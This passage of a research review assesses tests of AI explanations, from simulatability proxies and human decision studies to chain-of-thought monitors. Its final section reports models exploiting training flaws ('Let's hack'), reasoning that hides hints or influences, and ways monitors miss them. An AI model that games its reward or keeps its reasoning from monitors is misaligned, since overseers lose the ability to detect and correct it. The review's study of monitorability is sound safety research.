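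To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gains for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | With the model's own explanations | With another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
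| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, and the differences are statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be so, but the table also shows that a model that knew only the question and the answer could provide around nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the "positive case" therefore supports explanations in general rather than models' knowledge of themselves.

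### People gained confidence but little accuracy

A month earlier, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reported a similar test that included people. It used the same kind of yes/no questions as Chen and colleagues, with explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Language models generated some of the new questions, and others followed rules based on pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. These rules included changing "all" to "some", replacing a word with a near-synonym, adding a relevant fact, and altering an assumption behind the question.

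With explanations, a weaker language model's accuracy at predicting answers rose by about 31 percentage points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. But the accuracy of 28 volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 700 predictions in each condition. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models, but their figures for people are better evidence that explanations make people feel they understand the model than that explanations help people predict it.

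The volunteers' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. Some follow-up questions were so close to the original that volunteers could already predict the answer. In other cases the explanation didn't mention the condition that had changed. A few volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

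In both studies, explanations helped language models predict other language models, and stronger observers gained less. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, accuracy rose by about 12 points for the weakest observer and 5 for the strongest. These gains are about 34% and 23% of the maximum possible, so even a normalized gain depends partly on the observer. In both studies, a long chain of thought was no more helpful than a short explanation written for the user. In the February study it was less helpful, perhaps because it was about five times as long.

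The two studies differ in which mistakes the explanations corrected. The observers in the February study expected too many changes. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different answer 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Hong and Roth's model observers tended to repeat the original answer, and explanations usually reduced this tendency. This is mildly encouraging, because explanations that merely pushed observers towards "no change" could not have had both effects.

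The studies don't show whether people would benefit as much as models do. The February study didn't test people, and Hong and Roth's volunteers saw explanations from GPT-4, which is several generations old. The model observers in Hong and Roth's study could also decide that an answer was impossible to infer, while people had to guess, so some of the models' larger gain may have come from guessing more often.

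### When the observer is a language model

Researchers use language models as observers because the models can make thousands of predictions cheaply, but it is less clear whether they can stand in for people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human observers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but they asked only which answer the explanation implied. In Hong and Roth's less restricted test, the model's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

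A language model may also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with classifiers that sorted texts into categories, such as biographies by occupation. They chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, so an observer that always gave the correct category would score 50%. Observers given only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several data sets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

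One remedy is to hide the category names, so the observer must choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that this brings label leakage back. They wrote dummy explanations that gave only the name of the predicted category, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. These contain no information about how the classifier works, yet they outscored all the real concept-based explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in any test that hides the names.

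Clearer instructions for the observer are not an easy fix either. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) prompts the observer to predict the other model's answer and not to give its own. When Poché and colleagues added a similar instruction, scores generally fell.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark designed to block both shortcuts. Its yes/no questions, on matters such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, have no agreed answer, so the observer can't predict the model by working out the right one. The observer, GPT-4, sees ten of the model's answers to similar questions, with explanations. It then predicts how likely the model is to answer "yes" to a new question, without seeing an explanation for that question, which could leak the answer. The new questions include details absent from the examples, so copying the closest example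 is not enough.

None of the four kinds of explanation that Mills and colleagues tested reliably improved predictions. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. For one model, the average error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without them and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When they replaced the language model with a simple formula, a vague but true description of the formula reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people who took part of the test also did no better overall with explanations, although some kinds helped them with the hiring questions.

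This result is compatible with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The models in *ALMANACS* were small even for 2023 and may have explained themselves badly. The *ALMANACS* test is also harder, because the observer must infer a general pattern from explanations of other cases, whereas in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* the explanation concerned a nearly identical case.

### Predicting the answer without knowing the reason

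A prediction test exposes a false account of a model only if it includes inputs on which the false and true accounts disagree. For example, a test of whether the wolf classifier responds to winter or to snow would need an image such as a husky on bare ground in January. In one dilemma from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A test that changed only the weather would have made the explanation look accurate.

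An explanation can also help an observer predict a model by drawing on general knowledge instead of knowledge of that model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain small classifiers without using any tools to examine them. An observer used the explanations to predict whether a change to the input would raise or lower the classifier's output. For a classifier of defendants' risk of reoffending, the observer was right 78% of the time. When the researchers removed the number of previous crimes from the data and retrained the classifier, the observer's accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing. The original explanations had probably described what usually predicts reoffending, which happened to match what the classifier had learned. Kim and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, not proof, because retraining may have changed the classifier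 in other ways and the effect varied between data sets.

The same concern applies to the February study, whose largest gain came from a diabetes data set that Kim and colleagues also used. Comparing predictions with and without explanations removes the effect of what the observer already knows, but not the effect of general medical knowledge that the explanation supplies. Other models' explanations also improved predictions, which suggests that such knowledge accounts for much of the gain. Even the small advantage of self-explanations could arise without the model having any access to the computation behind its diagnoses. A model that treats chest pain as important may mention it when explaining one diagnosis and rely on it in the next.

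Predicting a model's behaviour is enough for some purposes. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training models to write explanations that help others predict them. It gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". An auditor who knows this rule can tell when the model will refuse too much or too little without knowing the mechanism behind the refusals, but an engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know more.

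In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about behaviour whose causes nobody had planted. They had an AI agent search for odd responses, many of them to real users' requests, and experiment with changes to the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. An observer then had to judge whether changes like this would alter the behaviour.

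Karvonen and colleagues gave some observers tools that describe the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. Observers with these tools predicted no more accurately than observers who only read the conversation. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But for the edits that did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated only 0.6% of the time that one caused the other, so the observer still had to guess at the cause. Karvonen and colleagues point out that predicting the result has no value in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

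## Do good results on these tests carry over to real decisions?

An explanation can score well on a proxy without changing its user's decisions. Researchers can test directly whether a proxy predicts usefulness by scoring several explanations on it and then measuring which ones improve decisions in a real task, but few have done so. Many more have compared decisions made with and without explanations, which shows how often explanations help but not whether a proxy would have identified the helpful ones.

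### The fat content of meals

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) made a direct comparison in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI. The AI had to decide whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on the plate, and it was wrong about six of the meals. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

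In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw each meal with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's verdict, which is a test of simulatability. In the decision experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Eighteen of them worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations saw ones that used examples for half of the meals and ones that used ingredients for the other half.

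| | Predicting the AI, with examples | Predicting the AI, with ingredients | Judging the meal, with examples | Judging the meal, with ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred this style | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

People correctly predicted 64% of the AI's verdicts with either style, so neither came out ahead on the prediction test. In the decision experiment, people also did about equally well with either style when the AI was right (78% with examples, 81% with ingredients). But when the AI was wrong, people were much more likely to overrule it if they had examples. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which people could notice by comparing the meal with the example photographs.

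Preferences changed with the task. People who predicted what the AI would do preferred examples, while people who judged the meals preferred ingredients, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when shown ingredients. A developer who followed the preferences from the real task would therefore have chosen the worse style, whereas the preferences from the prediction test favored the better one. The experiments are therefore at least as strong evidence against relying on user ratings as against relying on prediction tests.

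### Whether people read the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to attention. People avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who has to predict an AI must study its explanation, but someone who has to judge a meal can look at the plate and only glance at the recommendation. In the prediction experiment, 61% of people said that the ingredients took more thought than the examples. The researchers suspect that people in the decision experiment avoided this effort by accepting the recommendation, and perhaps thought the AI was more competent because its explanation looked demanding.

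They found some support for this when they asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of the 11 preferred examples, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention. But these participants were mostly graduate students, who might have preferred examples anyway.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that people skip explanations. The researchers asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation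 did not follow the instruction.

That case was the easiest of the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so there was little reason to read on. Across all cases, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. People may read explanations mainly when they expect to learn something. Skipping them did no obvious harm. Final choices made in under two seconds were 75.1% accurate, compared with 66.8% for those taking more than 20 seconds, although people probably spent longer on the harder cases.

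Buçinca and colleagues did not measure attention, so their account remains a plausible guess. Their prediction test also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped. Participants could see the true fat content and would have matched the AI on about 75% of the meals by always giving the true answer, but they matched it on only 64%. A better prediction test might have shown a difference between the two styles of explanation.

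The difference on the AI's mistakes comes from 65 people who each saw about three mistakes per style. The researchers repeated both experiments and report the same main results, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But they compared only two styles of explanation, on one task, with online workers and an imaginary AI. The experiments are enough to show that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters in practice, but not to show how often this happens.

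### Easier to predict, no easier to use

The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also allow a direct comparison, because the same people predicted the model's estimates and made their own. Seeing inside the simpler model helped them predict its estimates but did not improve their own.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested a different decision. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York, and asked which model would be more accurate. The right answer was the model trained on New York listings, and the other was trained on Los Angeles listings. The explanations were bar charts showing between one and 19 features. Dinu and colleagues found no sign that the number of features affected how well people chose, although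 shorter charts might be expected to help if models with fewer features are easier to predict and prediction is a good proxy. They question whether simulatability is a suitable proxy. Their result is only loosely comparable with that of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who varied the size of the model rather than the length of the chart.

Their experiment also had a placebo, a chart of random numbers in the same format as the real explanations. People who saw it chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people who saw SHAP explanations. The other two explanations showed the coefficients of the simple linear models they explained, so they were as faithful as a chart of that length can be. Yet people who saw them chose correctly only 50.9% and 54.2% of the time.

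The placebo result is above 50% because of one version of the data, on which it reached 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, which would have been right in six of the ten comparisons. SHAP reached 69.5% on the same data, about nine points above the placebo. Comparing SHAP with 50% instead would have put its advantage at almost 20 points, but that would have included the benefit of information already on the screen. On the other version of the data, SHAP's advantage over the placebo was three points.

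### How often explanations improve decisions

Most of the remaining evidence comes from experiments that measure whether people decide better with explanations, without testing a proxy. If explanations rarely improve decisions, even those that score well on any given proxy will often fail to help. Still, an explanation that doesn't help is evidence against a proxy only if it scored well on that proxy, which the researchers usually didn't check.

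Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People with AI help did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

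Explanations made almost no difference to either comparison. The gain over people alone was 0.62 in the 142 results with explanations and 0.65 in the 228 without. The difference from the better of people alone or the AI alone was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations and more to other factors, such as how well people and the AI each perform on their own.

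That advice may be too strong. The results with and without explanations often come from different experiments, with different tasks and AIs. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the average could hide a real benefit. The results also vary widely, so an average near zero could include some explanations that help and others that harm.

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covered 44 studies from nine papers. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, it found that explanations often do not improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions achieve alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, reports that the meta-analysis also found explanations more effective for text than for tables of data.

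Studies need to compare explained recommendations with recommendations alone, because most of the benefit usually comes from the recommendation. In the experiment on meals, people were 46% accurate alone, 68% with the AI's recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation accounted for six of the 28 points gained, and people still did no better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment in which predictions made people more accurate and adding explanations had no significant effect. The researchers point out that they would have wrongly credited the explanations if they hadn't included a group that saw only predictions.

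Explanations do help in some experiments. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports one such result. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older studies and found that explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but did little to help them judge a text's sentiment. It is still unclear what distinguishes the cases where explanations help.

Explanations may help only when people find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers and found that only ten had experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive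 (*g* = 0.30), though its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This fits the idea that an explanation is a clue whose meaning people have to learn. Someone who discovers that the AI is usually wrong when it mentions a certain feature can use that knowledge in the next case. But the positive estimate is based on only 24 results, and no experiment in the collection randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also count 172 results with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues count 142, although Berger and colleagues report using the same data.

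People may also benefit when they can judge the answer themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may look worse when tested on people who know little about the task than they would with professionals.

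### Fraud analysts at an online shop

Two connected studies tested this with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real purchases from an online shop. The shop's existing model gave each purchase a risk score. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the purchase details, then added the score, and finally added explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method that scores features.

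The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, when they had only the details. Adding the risk score made them faster but much less accurate. All three kinds of explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it, so whether explanations helped depends on whether the comparison is with the score alone or with no model.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated Jesus and colleagues' experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. In the original experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of reviewed purchases in practice. Analysts had to approve or decline every purchase, although in their normal work they could pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. Jesus and colleagues also counted all mistakes equally,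 which a shop would not do.

The new study scored decisions by the money they lost:

percent dollar regret = (revenue lost through wrong decisions) / (revenue if every decision had been right)

Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, because the shop loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and may attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth three times the purchase (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8). Approving a legitimate purchase brings in four times its value, counting the sale and the customer's future purchases.

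Suppose two analysts review the same ten purchases of $100, two of them fraudulent, and each makes one mistake, so both are 90% accurate. The most the shop could earn is 8 × $400 = $3,200. The analyst who blocks a legitimate purchase loses $80, a regret of 2.5%, while the one who approves a fraudulent purchase loses $300, a regret of 9.4%.

The study also included two placebos. One highlighted random features of the purchase, and the other highlighted irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each condition.

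| What analysts saw | Dollar regret | Time per decision | Accuracy | Passed to a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 1.2% |
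| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 1.6% |

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each purchase passed to a senior colleague. Analysts were faster with the score, but explanations slowed them down again, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. No explanation significantly reduced the regret, and the placebos did about as well as the real methods.

Whether the model helped depends on the measure used. Showing analysts the risk score clearly improved their accuracy, from 76.6% to 82.2%, but made no significant financial difference, because they blocked fewer legitimate purchases without catching more of the expensive frauds. The choice of measure can't be the only reason the studies disagree about explanations, though, because accuracy with explanations was no better than with the score alone in the new study, whereas Jesus and colleagues had found an improvement. The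 lower rate of fraud or the option of asking a colleague may have mattered, or the earlier benefit may have been partly chance.

Both results are uncertain because they depend on only three analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues introduced the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by then. Each condition had 500 purchases, of which only about 75 (15%) were fraudulent, so a few expensive ones could change the regret considerably. The analysts also received no feedback, although they said in interviews that it was an important part of their normal work.

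The placebos provide a direct test of ratings as a proxy for usefulness. Analysts were more confident with the real explanations than with the score alone, and rated the quality of their information much lower with the placebos than with anything else. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a nonsensical one, but the sensible ones did not lead to better decisions. The comparison is also a crude test of faithfulness, because a random selection of features contains almost no information about the model. Explanations that do contain such information gave these analysts no measurable advantage. When the researchers asked what would help, the analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so they could find the relevant details faster.

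### Checking claims against the evidence

A fraud analyst can compare an explanation with the details of the purchase. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 ordinary people a similar opportunity in fact-checking. They showed them eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, its certainty and two documents the verdict was based on. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model called this false, with 31% certainty.

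One group saw an explanation of the verdict, in this case that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which listed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. A third saw only the verdict and certainty, restated as a sentence. Participants decided whether to use the model's verdict, which was wrong half the time, or do more research.

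| Explanation | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used either correct or wrong verdicts. People still found the explanations helpful, so here too ratings did not match decisions. The clearest effect was that people with explanations were less likely to open all the documents, perhaps because the explanation already summarised them. This may have saved them effort without making their decisions worse, but skipping documents would be a mistake if the explanation left out the passage that mattered.

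Warren and colleagues find their results encouraging because several earlier studies found that written explanations made people accept wrong answers more often. In the experiment on persuasive explanations, for example, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents protected their participants from this. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three of the 208 never opened one. Some said they noticed errors in the model's logic by reading its explanation.

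However, every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. The explanations also differed from those in earlier studies by quoting or summarising specific parts of the evidence. The documents or the form of the explanations could have prevented the harm, or the groups of about 70 people may have been too small to reveal it.

The pilot for this study revealed another obstacle to realistic testing. Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true. People could answer from the documents alone, so they often paid little attention to the model's verdict and explanation. To get them to engage with the AI, the researchers instead asked whether they would use the verdict, and limited them to five minutes per claim. These changes let the researchers study how people respond to explanations, but made the task less like ordinary fact-checking,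 where, judging by the pilot, many people probably wouldn't read the explanations.

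## Does a faithful chain of thought make a model easier to oversee?

People often skip explanations, but a program can read every word. Leading AI companies already run monitors, which are programs that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour so that someone can block or review the response. Most monitors are language models. Their success depends on monitorability, which is how well a given person or program can detect a specified behaviour from a model's reasoning and output. Researchers have often used the faithfulness of the reasoning as a proxy for monitorability.

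### Why monitors read the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour. First, models need it for hard problems. A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as text. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Second, models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Developers also usually reward reasoning models only for the final answer, so the reasoning is under less pressure than the answer to look harmless.

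Reading a model's chain of thought helps oversight only if the text is connected to what the model does, so faithfulness seems a natural thing to check. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how often models mentioned hints they had used to answer questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers concluded that monitoring is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least when the model can do the task without written reasoning. However, they inferred this from what the reasoning mentioned rather than from how well monitors performed.

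Korbak and colleagues describe such tests as a proxy for monitorability, but point out that most of them use simple questions and that they do not separate reasoning a model needs from reasoning it merely tends to write.

### Reasoning that the model needs

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues built on this distinction in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). As Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues describe it in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Emmons and colleagues argue that earlier failures occurred on tasks where the model had already worked out its answer internally and wrote the reasoning to justify it. Emmons and colleagues expect the reasoning to be monitorable when the model cannot reach its answer without writing it out.

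METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) supports this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to use, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out its reasoning. Only three of these responses plausibly left out both the model's steps and any mention of the clue.

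Bürger and colleagues object that a model may need to write out its reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. A model diagnosing a patient might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but account for the patient's age without mentioning it. The written reasoning would then be necessary for the diagnosis but would not reveal that age influenced it.

### Measuring monitorability directly

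*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors themselves. Bürger and colleagues explain that the experimenter chooses which property of a model's behaviour the monitor has to predict. Guan, Wang and colleagues used three types of test, according to *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026). Intervention tests change the input and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Process tests check whether the reasoning contains the steps needed for a solution. Outcome-property tests check whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a programming task.

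Intervention tests have a complication. Suppose a colleague's suggestion raises the share of responses that choose option D from 20% to 60%. Some of the responses would have chosen D anyway, and nobody can tell which. But at least (60 − 20) / 60, or two thirds, of the D answers must be due to the suggestion, so a good monitor should flag at least that many. The score is

monitorability = min(1, *F* / *R*) × √(*N*₀ × *N*₁)

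where *F* is the share of D answers that the monitor flags and *R* is the share that must be due to the suggestion. *N*₀ is the share of responses it correctly leaves unflagged when there was no suggestion, and *N*₁ is the same share when there was a suggestion but the model did not choose D. If the monitor flags half of the D answers and both *N*₀ and *N*₁ are 0.90, the score is (0.50 / 0.67) × 0.90 = 0.675. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The formula compares only rates, so a monitor could get full marks for flagging the right number of D answers without flagging the right ones.

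Guan and colleagues reported overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for leading reasoning models, according to Duzan and Stickland. Duzan and Stickland's own four tasks produced one similar score, 0.81, and three much lower ones, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.49. They influenced models with passing details, such as a remark that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. They also split the remark into a chain of facts that the model had to connect in writing. On one task, this raised the share of influenced choices that the monitor detected from 12% to 51%. Monitoring evidently works better when the model needs to write out its reasoning, though the monitor still missed about half of the influenced choices.

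Bürger and colleagues found a more complete failure in cases where a small model, Qwen3-8B, had less than a 1% chance of correctly diagnosing a thyroid condition without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another item in the record influenced at least 24%, but the chain of thought almost never presented either as a reason.

Bürger and colleagues then took reasoning that the model had written when the question lacked one of these details, and added the detail to the question just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the other item. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, although the reasoning did not mention it. They suspect that an influence becomes visible only when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to it. Their models had at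 most 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

A theorem by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, helps explain these results. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought, and *Y* whether the output shows the behaviour in question. For an ideal monitor,

gain in accuracy from reading *Z* ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

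where *I* is the mutual information, or how much the reasoning reveals about the behaviour beyond what the prompt reveals. The reasoning can tell a monitor a lot about the output and nothing about that particular behaviour. Conversely, a justification written afterwards can be informative, for example because it repeats part of the output.

A real monitor can fail in two further ways. It may predict the wrong output from the reasoning, or it may predict the output correctly and still not recognise the behaviour it is monitoring for. More faithful reasoning would not prevent the second failure.

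### A failed monitor and a successful one

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence that a chain of thought is faithful does not establish that it is monitorable, or vice versa. They present two case studies, mainly of an open model they call DeepSeek-14B.

In the security study, the model looked for vulnerabilities in code. Li and colleagues found a direction in its activations associated with whether its reasoning identified a vulnerability. When they replaced the activations' component along that direction with an average value, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same for each of five random directions changed the verdict in 5 to 11 cases. Replacing the component along the original direction also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the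 27 responses that had contained it. These results are causal evidence that internal states tied to the stated reasoning affect the output.

A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but still did worse than a rule that always answers "correct", the most common grade from a human expert.

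| Model that wrote the analyses | Jury's accuracy, three grades | Jury's accuracy, correct or not | Always answering "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In one case, the model wrote that null characters, which mark the end of a string, would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but the flaw did not exist, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. A second expert with the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the first (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while the jury's agreement with either expert was only about 0.15. The material was apparently enough for people to do better than the jury did.

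The comparison of 0.42 with 0.53 makes the jury look worse than it was. Many of its errors were confusions between "partially correct" and "incorrect". When those two grades are combined, the jury beat the simple rule for all three models, though not significantly. The simple rule is useless for oversight because it never catches a faulty analysis. For DeepSeek-14B, the jury withheld the grade "correct" from 25 of the 28 faulty analyses, but also from 17 of the 31 sound ones. A reviewer who could tolerate many false alarms would prefer the jury. Li and colleagues deliberately oversampled cases that a monitor had got wrong, so the jury's accuracy on ordinary cases may be higher.

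The other half of the comparison is also weak. The intervention on DeepSeek-14B had borderline statistical support (*p* = 0.051 for changed verdicts), and Li and colleagues do not claim that it proves the reasoning faithful. There was also little reason to expect faithfulness to help the jury, which had to judge whether an analysis of some code was right. A chain of thought can faithfully report a model's reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong about null characters.

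In the hint study, the prompt falsely said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain wrong answer. A monitor then judged whether the model had switched to that answer, and it was right in all 22 cases. However, the model gave the professor's answer in every switched case and the correct answer in all the others, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The monitor's success is therefore not evidence that the reasoning was useful.

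The study also did not establish whether the reasoning was faithful. In a larger set of 30 cases, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the professor, but a mention does not show that the text described the professor's influence correctly. Li and colleagues ran seven tests in which they copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, to find a place where this would selectively undo the hint's effect. None reliably identified one. The influence may be spread across the network, or the tests may have missed it.

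The two studies support the claim that a monitor's result is not a test of faithfulness. They are weaker evidence that a chain of thought can be faithful without being easy to monitor, or the reverse, because neither study established whether the reasoning was faithful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the two properties to be fully independent. Two cases also cannot show how often a more faithful chain of thought is easier to monitor, which anyone using faithfulness as a proxy needs to know.

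### Training models to reason more briefly

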